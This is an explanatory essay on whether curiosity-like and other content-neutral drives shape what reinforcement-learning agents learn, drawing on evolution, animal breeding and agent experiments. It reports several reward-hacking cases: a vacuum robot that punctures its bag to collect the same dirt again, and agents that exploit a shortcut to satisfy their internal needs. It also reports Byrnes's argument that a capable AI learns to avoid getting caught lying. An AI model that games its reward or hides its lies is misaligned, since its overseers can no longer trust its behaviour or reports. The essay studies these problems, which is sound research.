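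On Byrnes's account, human and squirrel cortexes learn in broadly similar ways but receive different rewards. In his deliberately simplified example, the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human brainstem rewards gaining social status. He compares this to a learning algorithm that becomes good at chess or at Go, depending on its reward and data.

In this picture, curiosity is one of many innate drives, including hunger, pain, disgust, fear of heights, and the social instincts behind love and guilt. Byrnes thinks an agent needs curiosity early on, when it knows nothing, but that curiosity alone would be "completely undirected". Such an agent might spend eternity studying the shapes of clouds, or mentally running a simple program that generates ever more intricate patterns, and never take an interest in people or technology. He suspects that newborns' attention to faces and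 speech helps prevent this in humans.

The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a reputation, yet people feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how Byrnes's theory connects inborn reactions to learned concepts like these. Parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, such as produce laughter. A baby laughs when something mildly alarming happens in safety, as in tickling or peekaboo. As the child grows, the predictor learns to respond to more abstract mixtures of alarm and safety, and eventually a joke can set off the inborn reaction. The genes specified the laughter and its first triggers, while later triggers such as jokes depend on experience.

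Much of this is still a hypothesis, as the Asterisk essay acknowledges. In support, the essay cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this pattern if most of the genome's detailed instructions were for those regions.

Evolution could have supplied many specific drives and still left experience to settle most of what an adult wants. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that it might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code to describe people's innate reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe everything one adult likes and wants.

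### Have humans abandoned fitness?

Evolved drives could be full of content and still fail to keep people doing what spreads their genes. Contraception is the usual example. The desire for sex once led fairly reliably to children, but people can now satisfy it without having any. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two. Ecoffet and colleagues add that in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, although hunger evolved to make people seek energy.

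Nate Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people do not pursue genetic fitness as a goal and regularly give some of it up for other things they value. Understanding evolution doesn't change this. People could now work out what would maximise their fitness and do it, but *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue, says they instead invent condoms and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

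In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell disagrees about what to measure and counts copies of human genes. By that standard, the evolution of human intelligence was an enormous success, since there are more than eight billion people. He adds that if intelligent species commonly turned against reproduction, we should expect to find traces of some that died out, such as intelligent dinosaurs or ancient relatives of the elephant that left ruined cities. This argument is weak. We would also expect to find no traces if such intelligence had evolved only once, and one surviving species is little evidence of how often others would fail.

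Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, likewise considers humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection", in a broad sense. Commenters object that she has replaced fitness with mere existence. One adds that her argument would support the prediction that AI will be good at surviving, which is different from doing what its developers want.

Others doubt that evolution had a goal for people to abandon. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not something selection aims at. A reply to Sotala accepts most of the biology but still calls natural selection a reasonable analogy for training that produces an agent with unintended goals.

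Soares and Cannell can both be right about the facts, because a population can grow to billions even when hardly anyone in it cares about gene copies. A designer who wanted only many copies would be satisfied so far, though Cannell's count mostly reflects growth from before the recent fall in birth rates. If the designer had wanted people to care about fitness, the design would have failed from the start. Developers who want an AI to share their goals are closer to this second designer, because they want it to keep behaving well when its circumstances change.

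Neither result is much evidence about neutral drives. People still have children largely because they want sex, or want children and become attached to them, and these drives are for specific things. Curiosity instead helped people learn enough about reproduction to separate sex from pregnancy, so they could satisfy the desire for sex without the result that had made that desire useful.

### What breeders can change

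Natural selection has no intentions, so it cannot show what a designer with a definite aim could achieve. Animal breeding is a better test. Besides the tame foxes, Ecoffet and colleagues cite dogs, which people bred from wolves for docility. Both cases suggest that people can redirect an animal that has its own evolved drives. The breeders had to recognise a tame animal and let it reproduce, but they did not need to know which genes or brain circuits made it tame.

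Breeding can also change what an animal learns about. Heyes and colleagues describe an experiment in which flies encountered surfaces that differed in colour and flavour, some containing bitter quinine. For some lines of flies, colour reliably signalled quinine, and the experimenters kept only eggs laid on surfaces of the safe colour. For other lines, they did the same with flavour. After 40 generations, the flies learned about the cue that had been reliable for their line but not about the other. The experimenters had directed the flies' learning towards one kind of cue, though each fly still had to learn from its own experience.

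Deliberate intervention can still fail, as it did with "killer bees" and cane toads. Breeders can see tameness in a single fox, but inspecting a single toad would not have revealed the damage the toads would do, because that depended on how they interacted with the rest of an ecosystem.

### How much of the analogy survives?

Human curiosity evolved alongside hunger, fear, affection and an inborn interest in other people, so the human case cannot show what an agent would learn from a neutral drive alone. Such an agent's interests could probably stray further from anything useful than human interests do, since nothing would draw it back to food, faces or voices.

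The analogy is more informative about a designer who combines curiosity with specific drives, and it gives that designer some grounds for both hope and worry. Natural selection did influence what animals learn, making monkeys more ready to fear snakes than flowers and drawing infants' attention to people. But it could do this only for things that a simple detector could pick out and that stayed much the same for many generations. It did not prepare people to fear electrical sockets, which are too recent, and it did not prevent contraception.

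Developers face part of the same difficulty. Turner imagines one who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the developer can't tell where the AI will store its concept of a tree, just as genes can't specify where a brain will store its concept of death. But the developer can stop training, examine what the AI has learned so far, and change the reward before continuing, whereas a person's inherited genes can't be revised in response to what that person learns.

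## What do agents driven by curiosity alone learn?

Researchers can study curiosity by itself in a program or robot by leaving out every other reward. Much of the direct evidence comes from experiments between 2006 and 2021, on agents far less capable than the best agents of 2026.

### Video games without the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested surprise-driven agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks, and two mazes. In the main experiments on the games and robots, the agents' only reward was their error in predicting what would happen next. The researchers used the game score to measure the agents' progress but not to train them.

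They also removed the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal what the designer wants. For example, in Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and an agent that earns one point for every moment it stays alive will get a high score with no other guidance. Without the signal, running out of lives only sent the agents back to the start. The agents still learned to avoid this, because they had seen the start so often that it held few surprises.

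Agents with one version of the surprise reward outscored an agent acting at random in 75 percent of the Atari games, and agents with another version did so in 70 percent. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, so the agent scored points as a by-product of seeking patterns it couldn't yet predict. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

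Random play is a low standard, though, and even the better version failed to beat it in a quarter of the Atari games. In some games the curious agents did worse than random. They played well in games where good play also brought new things to see, an overlap that Burda and colleagues attribute partly to the way people design games.

Pong shows that a curious agent can learn a skill without adopting the purpose its designer had in mind. The agent's rallies kept getting longer after its score had stopped improving, and Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising bounces of the ball rather than points. When they had curious agents control both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through background colours. This behaviour would have pleased a designer who wanted an agent that could return the ball, but not one who wanted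 an agent that tried to win.

### A television in the maze

None of the games produced the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent fixates on something random, so Burda and colleagues built a test for it in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from a goal and earned one point for reaching it. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, while an agent that also earned a surprise reward typically learned to reach it every time.

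The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after enough training. These agents had a reason to leave the television, because reaching the goal still earned a point. An agent rewarded only for surprise would presumably have found it harder to leave.

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck even without true randomness. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes such a robot discovering that it can run fast into a wall. The laws of mechanics determine how it will bounce, but the robot has too little information about its own body or the wall to predict it. It could go on hitting the wall indefinitely, and might damage itself.

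They argue for rewarding learning progress instead. In a simulation, they put a robot in an environment with some situations it could never learn to predict, and it consistently avoided them. Over 100 runs, it learned the interesting part of its environment about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues next tried the learning-progress drive on a physical robot, a Sony robot dog called AIBO. They put it on a baby's play mat with some toys. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a front leg, and crouch to bite. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. At the start, it had no information about how its movements affected these sensors.

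The robot's program began by treating all situations as one group. As experience accumulated, it divided them into smaller groups and kept a separate record of its prediction errors in each. Most of the time it chose an action from the group in which its errors had recently fallen fastest. In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, the robot went through these stages:

1. It acted at random and rarely saw or touched a toy.
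2. It stopped biting and bashing, and just looked around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed, without looking at any toy in particular.
5. It looked around one of the toys, learning how the toy entered and left its view.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully.
7. It bashed the toy that it could set swinging, again often successfully.

Nobody had programmed the robot to bite or bash these toys. To find out how much the sequence varied, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The full pattern, in which the robot looked around first, then bit aimlessly before biting with good aim and bashed aimlessly before bashing with good aim, appeared in 34 percent of runs. A majority of runs fitted the pattern if the robot didn't have to look around first. Biting usually came before bashing. Every run reached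 a period of repeated successful biting, and 78 percent reached one of successful bashing. A few runs were very different, including one in which well-aimed bashing appeared before the robot had concentrated on anything else.

The usual order matches the number of settings the robot had to control. Looking took two, biting three and bashing four. A designer who knew this could have predicted that biting would probably come before bashing, even though the drive doesn't refer to either. So in this small world the designer could predict the robot's skills quite well, but their order less well.

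The world was also unusually easy to predict. Oudeyer and colleagues deliberately let the toys come to rest after every action, so nothing the robot did could change what it would find next. In the earlier example of the locked room, opening the door gave the agent a radio to learn about. No action on the play mat gave the robot access to anything new, so the results provide little evidence about how well a designer could predict what an agent learns when one discovery leads to another.

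### Skills that appear and then disappear

A curious agent's skills also depend on when training stops. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid robot on surprise alone, for 100,000 episodes each. The arm's episodes lasted 20 seconds each, or about 23 days of simulated practice in total. Its workspace was a bin with sloping walls that held a red cube and a blue cube. The table gives approximate times from one run of each robot.

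| Episodes | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | Begins pushing both cubes around | Learns to stay upright |
| 15,000 | Settles on the red cube and starts lifting it | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 25,000–30,000 | Lifts a cube reliably without using the slopes | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes long distances, close to the ground | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling and sits down |
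| 55,000 | Continues moving cubes around | Returns to walking, with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, with variations |
| 80,000 | Starts moving both cubes at once | Continues varying earlier movements |

The arm's behaviour keeps changing because the reward changes. While the arm is still bad at predicting what a lifted cube will do, lifting earns a high reward. As its predictions improve, the reward falls and training reinforces other behaviours. The same neural network controls all the arm's movements, so learning a new behaviour can overwrite an old one, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The arm lifted the red cube consistently between about 20,000 and 35,000 episodes before its behaviour changed.

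The arm could presumably still predict the results of lifting for some time after it stopped doing it, because otherwise lifting would have become surprising again and earned a high reward. Forgetting of this kind may explain why the humanoid went back to balancing, though it also added new variations, which would have been surprising anyway.

Groth and colleagues preserved the lost skills by saving a copy of the agent every 100 episodes. They then trained a new agent to lift the red cube and let it use five saved copies, picked at random from one period of the earlier training. Copies from between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes made learning much faster. They helped about as much as extra rewards designed by hand to teach the arm to reach for the cube and move it.

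A designer can therefore benefit from skills they didn't predict. But someone has to recognise which copies are worth keeping, which Groth and colleagues regard as an open problem. They could measure reaching, lifting and walking because they already had a reward function for each, but they had none for balancing a cube on its corner and noticed that skill by watching.

### Testing the robot on tasks it hasn't seen

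You can't tell whether an agent has learned anything useful by watching it play. Baldassarre points out that intrinsic drives are hard to evaluate because their benefits come later, when the agent uses its knowledge for something else. One solution is to let the agent explore with no outside task or reward, then test it on tasks it didn't know about while exploring.

The Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning (REAL) competition works this way. Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020) report in *REAL-2019* that the first edition ran for six months and attracted 75 subscribers, six of whom became finalists. The competition proved very hard because contestants had to solve several problems at once that researchers usually study separately, such as exploring, recognising objects and remembering old skills while learning new ones.

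The organisers later built their own robots for the benchmark. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm at a table with a shelf and up to three objects (a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle). The arm has about 21 hours of simulated time to explore, then faces 50 tasks. In each task, it sees a picture of where the objects should be and has 50 seconds to put them there.

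An object exactly on its target scores 1, and the score halves with every 5 centimetres of distance from the target, so an object 10 centimetres away scores 0.25. The table shows average scores with one object, for robots that had to locate it from camera images alone. Some robots could use a ready-made sweeping movement across the tabletop, while others had to control each joint directly.

| Robot | Score with sweeping movement | Score with joint control |
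|---|---|---|
| Acts at random in the tests | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| Explores at random, then plans using what it learned | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| Explores with an intrinsic drive, then plans using what it learned | 0.234 | 0.149 |

Exploration clearly helped, since the robots that used what they had learned did far better than the one that acted at random. But most of the benefit didn't depend on curiosity. Only the robot in the last row had an intrinsic drive, which made it prefer actions it expected to change what the camera saw. It beat the robot that explored at random by only about 0.01, which could be due to chance.

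With the intrinsic drive, the robot came to hit the object in about half its attempts, compared with about one in six for random sweeps. The extra hits helped little because the random explorer already hit the object often enough. Its score stopped improving after about 8,000 actions, and it had gained most of its ability in the first 2,000. Cartoni and colleagues conclude that the robot should explore to find the particular actions its planner needs, such as more precise movements or ways to lift an object onto the shelf. With joint control and random exploration, the robot learned to knock objects off the shelf but never to put them there. An intrinsic drive that simply favours change gives the robot no reason to prefer putting objects on the shelf to knocking them off.

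The tests were much harder with a second object. The robot that had explored at random scored 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions in the tests. These results come from early systems and don't set a limit on what curious robots can learn, but they show that a drive can greatly increase the activity it favours with almost no effect on performance in the tasks a designer cares about.

### What the agent can be surprised by

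All these agents needed someone to decide what their predictions would be about. An agent playing a video game rarely tries to predict the next screen in full. A program first converts the screen into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the agent predicts those. The surprise reward that Burda and colleagues used is:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the agent's action and x′ is the next observation. The function φ turns an observation into features, and f is the agent's prediction of those features. If two screens have the same features, the agent can't earn any reward for the difference between them. If a designer doubles a feature's scale, errors in predicting it count four times as much, because the formula squares them.

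The formula is content-neutral, but φ determines what it applies to. Burda and colleagues compared several versions of φ, the most literal of which left the screen unchanged, so the agent had to predict every pixel. This worked badly in every environment where they tested it, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. The agents learned well only when φ discarded some of the image.

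One of the better versions used a network that predicts an action from the screens before and after it. The features it learns represent whatever the agent's actions affect and need not represent anything else. In a driving game, for example, they might include the car's position but not the clouds. An agent with these features would have little curiosity about the clouds or an approaching storm. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that such features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

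The television slowed the agent down even though these features should, in principle, also protect an agent from some kinds of noise. This is probably because the agent controlled the channel. The network has to guess whether the agent pressed the button, and representing what is on the screen helps it do so.

Another version used a network with random weights that never changed, so nobody had chosen what information it would keep. It did nearly as well on the Atari games, but the choice of features seemed to affect which skills carried over to new places. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and moved them to other levels. Earlier training helped on another daytime level with either the random or the action-guessing features, but on a level with night-time colours it helped only with the action-guessing features.

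The robots' features had more specific content. The play-mat robot could detect whether it was biting something, whether an object was swinging, and whether the tags that researchers had stuck on the toys were present. It had no sensor for a toy's colour or texture, so it couldn't be curious about either. Even with so few features, the designers did not fully control what the robot detected, because the sensor for swinging objects also reacted to people walking past.

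Groth and colleagues gave their robot arm 72 numbers to predict. Of these, 24 described the arm and 48 described the two cubes, including their positions, rotation and speed. Some of the 48 gave a cube's type and size, which never changed and so could not stay surprising. The researchers note that the arm kept interacting with the cubes and didn't fall into extreme behaviour such as spinning, as agents in related work had. But apart from the arm's own movements, the cubes were the only possible source of surprise. The humanoid's 49 numbers all described its own body, and it learned to balance, walk and sit.

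Content can also enter through the rules for ending an episode and the filtering of what the agent sees. The humanoid's episodes ended early if its hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright, which cut off any further reward, so it learned to stand partly in response to this rule. Burda and colleagues had removed end-of-game signals to avoid this kind of influence. In the REAL experiments, Cartoni and colleagues filtered out parts of the picture that rarely changed, because they assumed the robot should learn about things it could move.

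A drive that is neutral in principle may not be neutral in practice, because a designer who picks its features also influences what the agent learns about. This counts against the claim that the designer sets only a style of learning. Picking features lets the designer exclude some subjects and roughly aim at others, but neither kind of control is complete. An agent can still learn about something outside its features if doing so helps it reach surprises. Burda's agents could do this because they chose their actions from the full image. A designer who uses random or learned features also may not know what those features leave out.

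### Would curiosity find its way to people?

A curious agent in a small environment has few ways to waste its time. Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell have debated online what a curious agent would do with far more options.

Byrnes fears that a curious AI might run a simple program called Rule 110 in its head forever. The program repeatedly updates a row of cells, each of them on or off. A cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, yet the row develops increasingly complicated patterns. To keep an AI from fixating on such a program, he thinks its curiosity needs a supplement that directs attention to people, like the inborn response to speech in human infants.

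Cannell doubts that infants need this response, because they hear speech all day and any competent learning system would model something so common. An inborn speech detector might speed this up a little. He also thinks that empowerment largely drives the brain. He considers it more robust than curiosity about what will happen next, and thinks it would not get stuck on something like Rule 110. In his view, a baby that seeks influence over what it hears will learn to talk. Once it understands that other people can act, it will try to influence them too, which is how Cannell explains the desire for social status.

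An interest in influencing people is different from caring about them. Cannell treats empathy and altruism as a separate part of the brain's motivation, which designers would have to add to an AI. If he is right, an agent with only an empowerment drive would pay attention to people because controlling them is useful.

An extension of the play-mat experiment gives his side some support. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) gave a robot dog the ability to make sounds and placed an "adult" robot nearby. The adult imitated the dog's sounds in a lower voice, but only if the dog was looking at it. The dog's only drive was for learning progress. It had no drive to communicate, and at first it could not tell that the adult was more than another object. It began by trying out its head, mouth, legs and voice separately, then learned which toys to bite and bash. In most runs, it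 ended up concentrating on making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies.

This experiment shows that a neutral drive can lead to social interaction, but the environment made that outcome likely. The robot had only two toys besides the adult, and its voice was useful only for getting a reply. The sounds varied continuously in pitch and length, while the toys produced only yes-or-no signals, so the adult offered more to learn. Oudeyer and Kaplan acknowledge that they designed the robot and its surroundings to make communication special. The robot's interest might not have lasted, since the reward for learning progress disappears once the replies become predictable. The experiment also tested learning progress, but Cannell's argument relies mainly on empowerment.

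The television in the maze is some evidence for Byrnes's view, because it shows that a surprise-driven agent can waste a great deal of time on something pointless. Rule 110 is a different kind of distraction, because it contains no randomness and an agent can keep discovering new regularities in it. A drive for learning progress keeps an agent from getting stuck at the television, which offers nothing to learn, but it would not necessarily draw the agent away from a puzzle that always offers more. None of the agents in these experiments faced such a puzzle, and none could run programs internally. The arm's continued play with its cubes is therefore only weak evidence against Byrnes's view.

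Empowerment may not avoid the problem either. An agent can earn the reward by controlling something whether or not that thing matters, as with the display in the thought experiment by Viteri and colleagues.

What an agent driven by empowerment learns depends partly on what the formula measures influence over. If it counts the agent's own thoughts, a mind that can run any program already has enormous influence without touching the world. If it counts only the state of the outside world, running Rule 110 in its head brings the agent no reward. Cannell prefers the second version, and suggests that a designer could also give extra weight to influence over people and other agents. Either decision would help direct the agent towards the world or towards people, but the designer would be making it, just as a designer chooses the features for a surprise reward. The play mat is too easy a test of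 Cannell's claim that the drive turns to people by itself. A harder test would let the agent choose between a person who responds to it and a puzzle that it can control and never exhaust.

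## Can designers find a drive that produces the content they want?

A designer can train some agents with a drive, score the results by their own standard, change the drive and try again. Ev did this with a few groups in Africa before she left. Like the fox breeders, the designer does not need to understand why one version works better than another.

### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into what researchers now call the optimal reward problem. It has two levels. At the lower level, an agent learns in the usual way, trying to earn as much as it can of some internal reward. At the upper level, the designer compares internal rewards by how well the resulting agents score on the designer's own measure:

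r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of internal rewards the designer considers, and h is the lifetime history of an agent that learns from reward r. F(h) is the designer's score for that history. E is the average over a chosen range of environments and the chance events within them. The reward with the highest average score is r*.

Designers can reward the agent with their own measure. R includes that option, so r* can't do worse than it on average in those environments. It can do better because agents have limits. For example, an agent may live too briefly to learn from rare successes, or may be unable to see what matters. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat choosing an agent's internal goals as part of designing it, and argue that well-chosen goals improve its performance. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time,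 a suitable learning algorithm and an unchanging environment would need only the designer's measure. The best drive therefore depends on the agent as well as the environment.

### Boxes without food

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in different corners. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after it opened the box. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. The designer scored the agent by how many times it ate.

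The internal reward could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was closed, just opened or fully open. It could not depend on where the agent was. The researchers tried 54,000 such rewards under two conditions. In one, the boxes provided food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food during the first half. These were the best rewards:

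| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

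When food was available throughout, the best reward function gave the agent a positive reward for opening a box even before it ate. When food came late, opening a box only reduced the agent's penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 per step. This still encouraged it to open boxes, because only the differences between rewards affect which behaviour is best. Adding 0.05 to every number in the last column would raise the reward for opening a box to 0.04 without changing the best behaviour.

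The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes with no food in them. It learned where they were and how to reach them, so it was ready when the food arrived. It also learned to run back and forth between them, because the trip usually took less time than an open box took to close. An agent given the best reward based only on eating mostly waited by one box. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time, but those agents ate less.

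The winning drive favoured boxes in particular, so it was not content-neutral. If the researchers had not let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, none of the rewards they tried could have encouraged opening one. They left the agent to learn where the boxes were, because that varied between environments.

Designers can use the same method to select a neutral drive. In a second experiment, the agent looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It couldn't see the worm until it reached the end of that corridor, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the agent had not recently taken in the same situation. The best mix gave the bonus almost seven times the weight of eating. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average, compared with 61 for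 agents that acted at random. Agents rewarded only for eating averaged about one, because they had a faulty model of where worms would appear and got stuck.

### What carries over to new agents and tasks

Trying rewards one at a time is slow, as the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used a faster method. They calculated how a small change in the internal reward would affect the agent's learning, and therefore its score, and repeatedly adjusted the reward to raise the score. Their reward was a neural network that took the agent's entire history as input, and the agents learned from this reward alone.

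In one test, an agent could collect three objects whose values stayed fixed for its lifetime. B was always bad, C was always good, and A could be either. The learned reward discouraged the agent from visiting B and encouraged it to try A and C once each, then keep returning to the better one. In another test, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the reward began to penalise the object the agent currently preferred, which made the agent quicker to switch objects.

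The researchers then gave the learned reward to new agents. It still worked when they reversed the agents' controls, added diagonal moves or used a different learning algorithm. Policies transferred from earlier agents did poorly with reversed controls, because they specified which action to take. The reward depended on what the agent reached, so a new agent could learn for itself which actions to take. But all these agents faced the same kinds of task that the researchers had used to train the reward.

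Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, tested transfer to much less similar tasks. They searched for short programs that calculate a curiosity reward, scoring each by how many different squares an agent visited in a simulated room. After removing duplicates and obvious failures, they had about 52,000 programs and tried half of them, using 13 days of processor time.

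The best program was new to the researchers and surprisingly simple. It learns to predict which action the agent will take in each situation, and rewards a step when the predictions before and after it differ widely. The researchers used the best programs to train agents to land a simulated spacecraft, swing up a jointed pendulum, and control a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". On the hopper and the ant, the programs did about as well as curiosity rewards designed by people.

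These agents also received each task's own reward, which gradually replaced curiosity over their lifetimes. The researchers had worked out this schedule on the spacecraft task, which was therefore not entirely new.

Alet and colleagues scored their programs on how widely an agent explored, regardless of what it found. This selected for a better style of learning, which is probably why the programs worked on such different tasks. Zheng and colleagues instead selected for specific content, such as avoiding B, which is useful only in a world that contains B. A designer who wants a drive to produce particular knowledge or skills may have to accept that it will work in fewer environments. Belikov reports only some progress towards intrinsic rewards that work across different environments, and notes that existing ones fail in characteristic ways.

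More recent work has extended reward search to language models. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, trained a small model to write reward formulas for a larger one. Each formula combined four scores, one for finishing the task and three for the quality of the agent's steps early, midway and late in its attempt. After each round, training made the small model more likely to write formulas like those whose agents had done best. The search has the same two levels, although these rewards are not curiosity drives.

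The researchers trained agents on four kinds of household task, described in text, and tested them on two other kinds. With the best single formula, agents succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when rewarded only for finishing the task and 56 percent with the strongest hand-designed method. A version that chose a new formula at each stage of training reached 76 percent. Transfer was weaker in a set of simulated science tasks, where the multi-formula version succeeded 98 percent of the time on familiar kinds of task but only 31 percent on new kinds.

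### How this search differs from evolution's

Evolution has the same two levels, with natural selection at the upper one. Alet and colleagues hypothesize that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life leads to experiences that are useful later.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an individual's fitness also depends on the rest of the population, so the best internal reward keeps changing as the population evolves. Unlike evolution, a designer can choose a measure of success and keep it fixed, but can also choose a bad one. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its bag so it can collect the same dirt again. A designer who searched for the drive with the highest score on that measure might select one that helps the robot learn this trick faster.

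Designers can also sometimes read the resulting drive. MIT News reports that people can take apart Alet and colleagues' curiosity programs to see how they make decisions, although the researchers struggled to understand one of the best. Cheng and colleagues warn that automatically generated rewards can create unintended incentives, and recommend inspecting the formulas before using them. Inspection can reveal that a drive favours boxes, for example, but not what an agent with a neutral drive will learn about.

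Evolution's great advantage over designers is that its trials are more numerous and more realistic. It has tested drives on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, in the world where those animals had to live. In many of these searches, designers test at most thousands of candidates, usually in a simplified world, and each test may require training an agent from scratch.

### Letting users adjust the reward

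The searches so far end before anyone uses the agent. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that users' feedback should keep adjusting an agent's reward function. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network could turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's feedback would change how the network combines them. In terms of the optimal reward problem, the user's satisfaction is F and the network supplies r.

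Silver and Sutton argue that a little feedback could guide a great deal of learning, and that people could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. For example, if an AI were maximising the production of paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes objects that adjusting a reward function is useless if every available version is dangerous. He imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable settings, where every combination of settings produces a bad AI, and calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Similarly, if the researchers in the box experiment had not let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, no amount of searching would have produced a reward for opening them.

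Byrnes expects every version to be dangerous because nearly all reward functions depend only on an AI's visible behaviour. A penalty for lying then has the same effect as a penalty for getting caught, and he expects a capable AI to learn to avoid getting caught. User feedback has the same weakness, since users can't object to a lie they haven't noticed. Computing the reward with a larger neural network would not solve this if the network's inputs were the same for an honest AI and a successful liar. Curiosity is a rare exception because its reward depends on the agent's own predictions, but it doesn't favour honesty.

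The snake pit analogy is right that designers can't find a good reward function in a set that contains only bad ones, but it doesn't establish that Silver and Sutton's set is like that. Byrnes's argument that it is depends on a prediction about what capable AIs will learn. Someone could reasonably expect instead that an AI penalized for many of its lies would become more honest in general.

Byrnes wants researchers to create a field of reward function design to study which reward functions, if any, produce an AI that isn't ruthless in pursuing power. He thinks human social instincts are evidence that some exist, because innate drives lead many people to care about others. To answer his objection, researchers would need to describe a set of reward functions precisely enough to program them, and at least some of the set would have to produce a good AI. They could then find the right settings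 by trial and error, which Byrnes accepts would be necessary because he wouldn't know how strong each drive should be without data. But he warns that the tests could be misleading. An AI might show compassion in a simulation full of other AIs but be indifferent to humans.

Even a good reward function would not fully determine an agent's goals. Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their reward function. A designer would find it hard to predict an agent that could change its reward function like this.

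### A shortcut that was missing from the tests

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, November 2026) reports an experiment in which a drive that passed its tests failed after a small change to the environment. Metoyer searched for a combination of four drives, which rewarded an agent for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door or box. Each drive worked somewhat like hunger. The agent earned reward by satisfying a need, and the need might or might not return. It also earned reward for completing its task.

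Metoyer selected the drives on two tasks involving keys, doors and boxes, then tried them on a third. Agents with the winning combination learned the new task much better than agents with only the task reward or with a standard novelty bonus, but they mastered it in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents with an older, hand-designed reward that responded specifically to keys and the locked door mastered it in all 20. That reward also differed in how the need to open the door returned, so its focus on keys and the door may not explain the whole gap.

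Metoyer then went back to one of the original tasks and added an action that instantly satisfied all four needs. The agents mastered the task in all 20 runs without this shortcut, but in only 4 with it. Agents with the shortcut learned less on average than agents that had no internal drives.

The shortcut let an agent collect nearly all the internal reward available in an episode without touching the key. The search had not selected for drives that resist such shortcuts, because none of its agents had an action like this. Metoyer recommends that designers select drives in environments that include the shortcuts they can anticipate, and use tasks that differ more in structure. This would protect against those shortcuts, but an agent that explores may find others, as the lock-picking agent found the radio.

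## Does adding an extrinsic reward aim an agent's curiosity?

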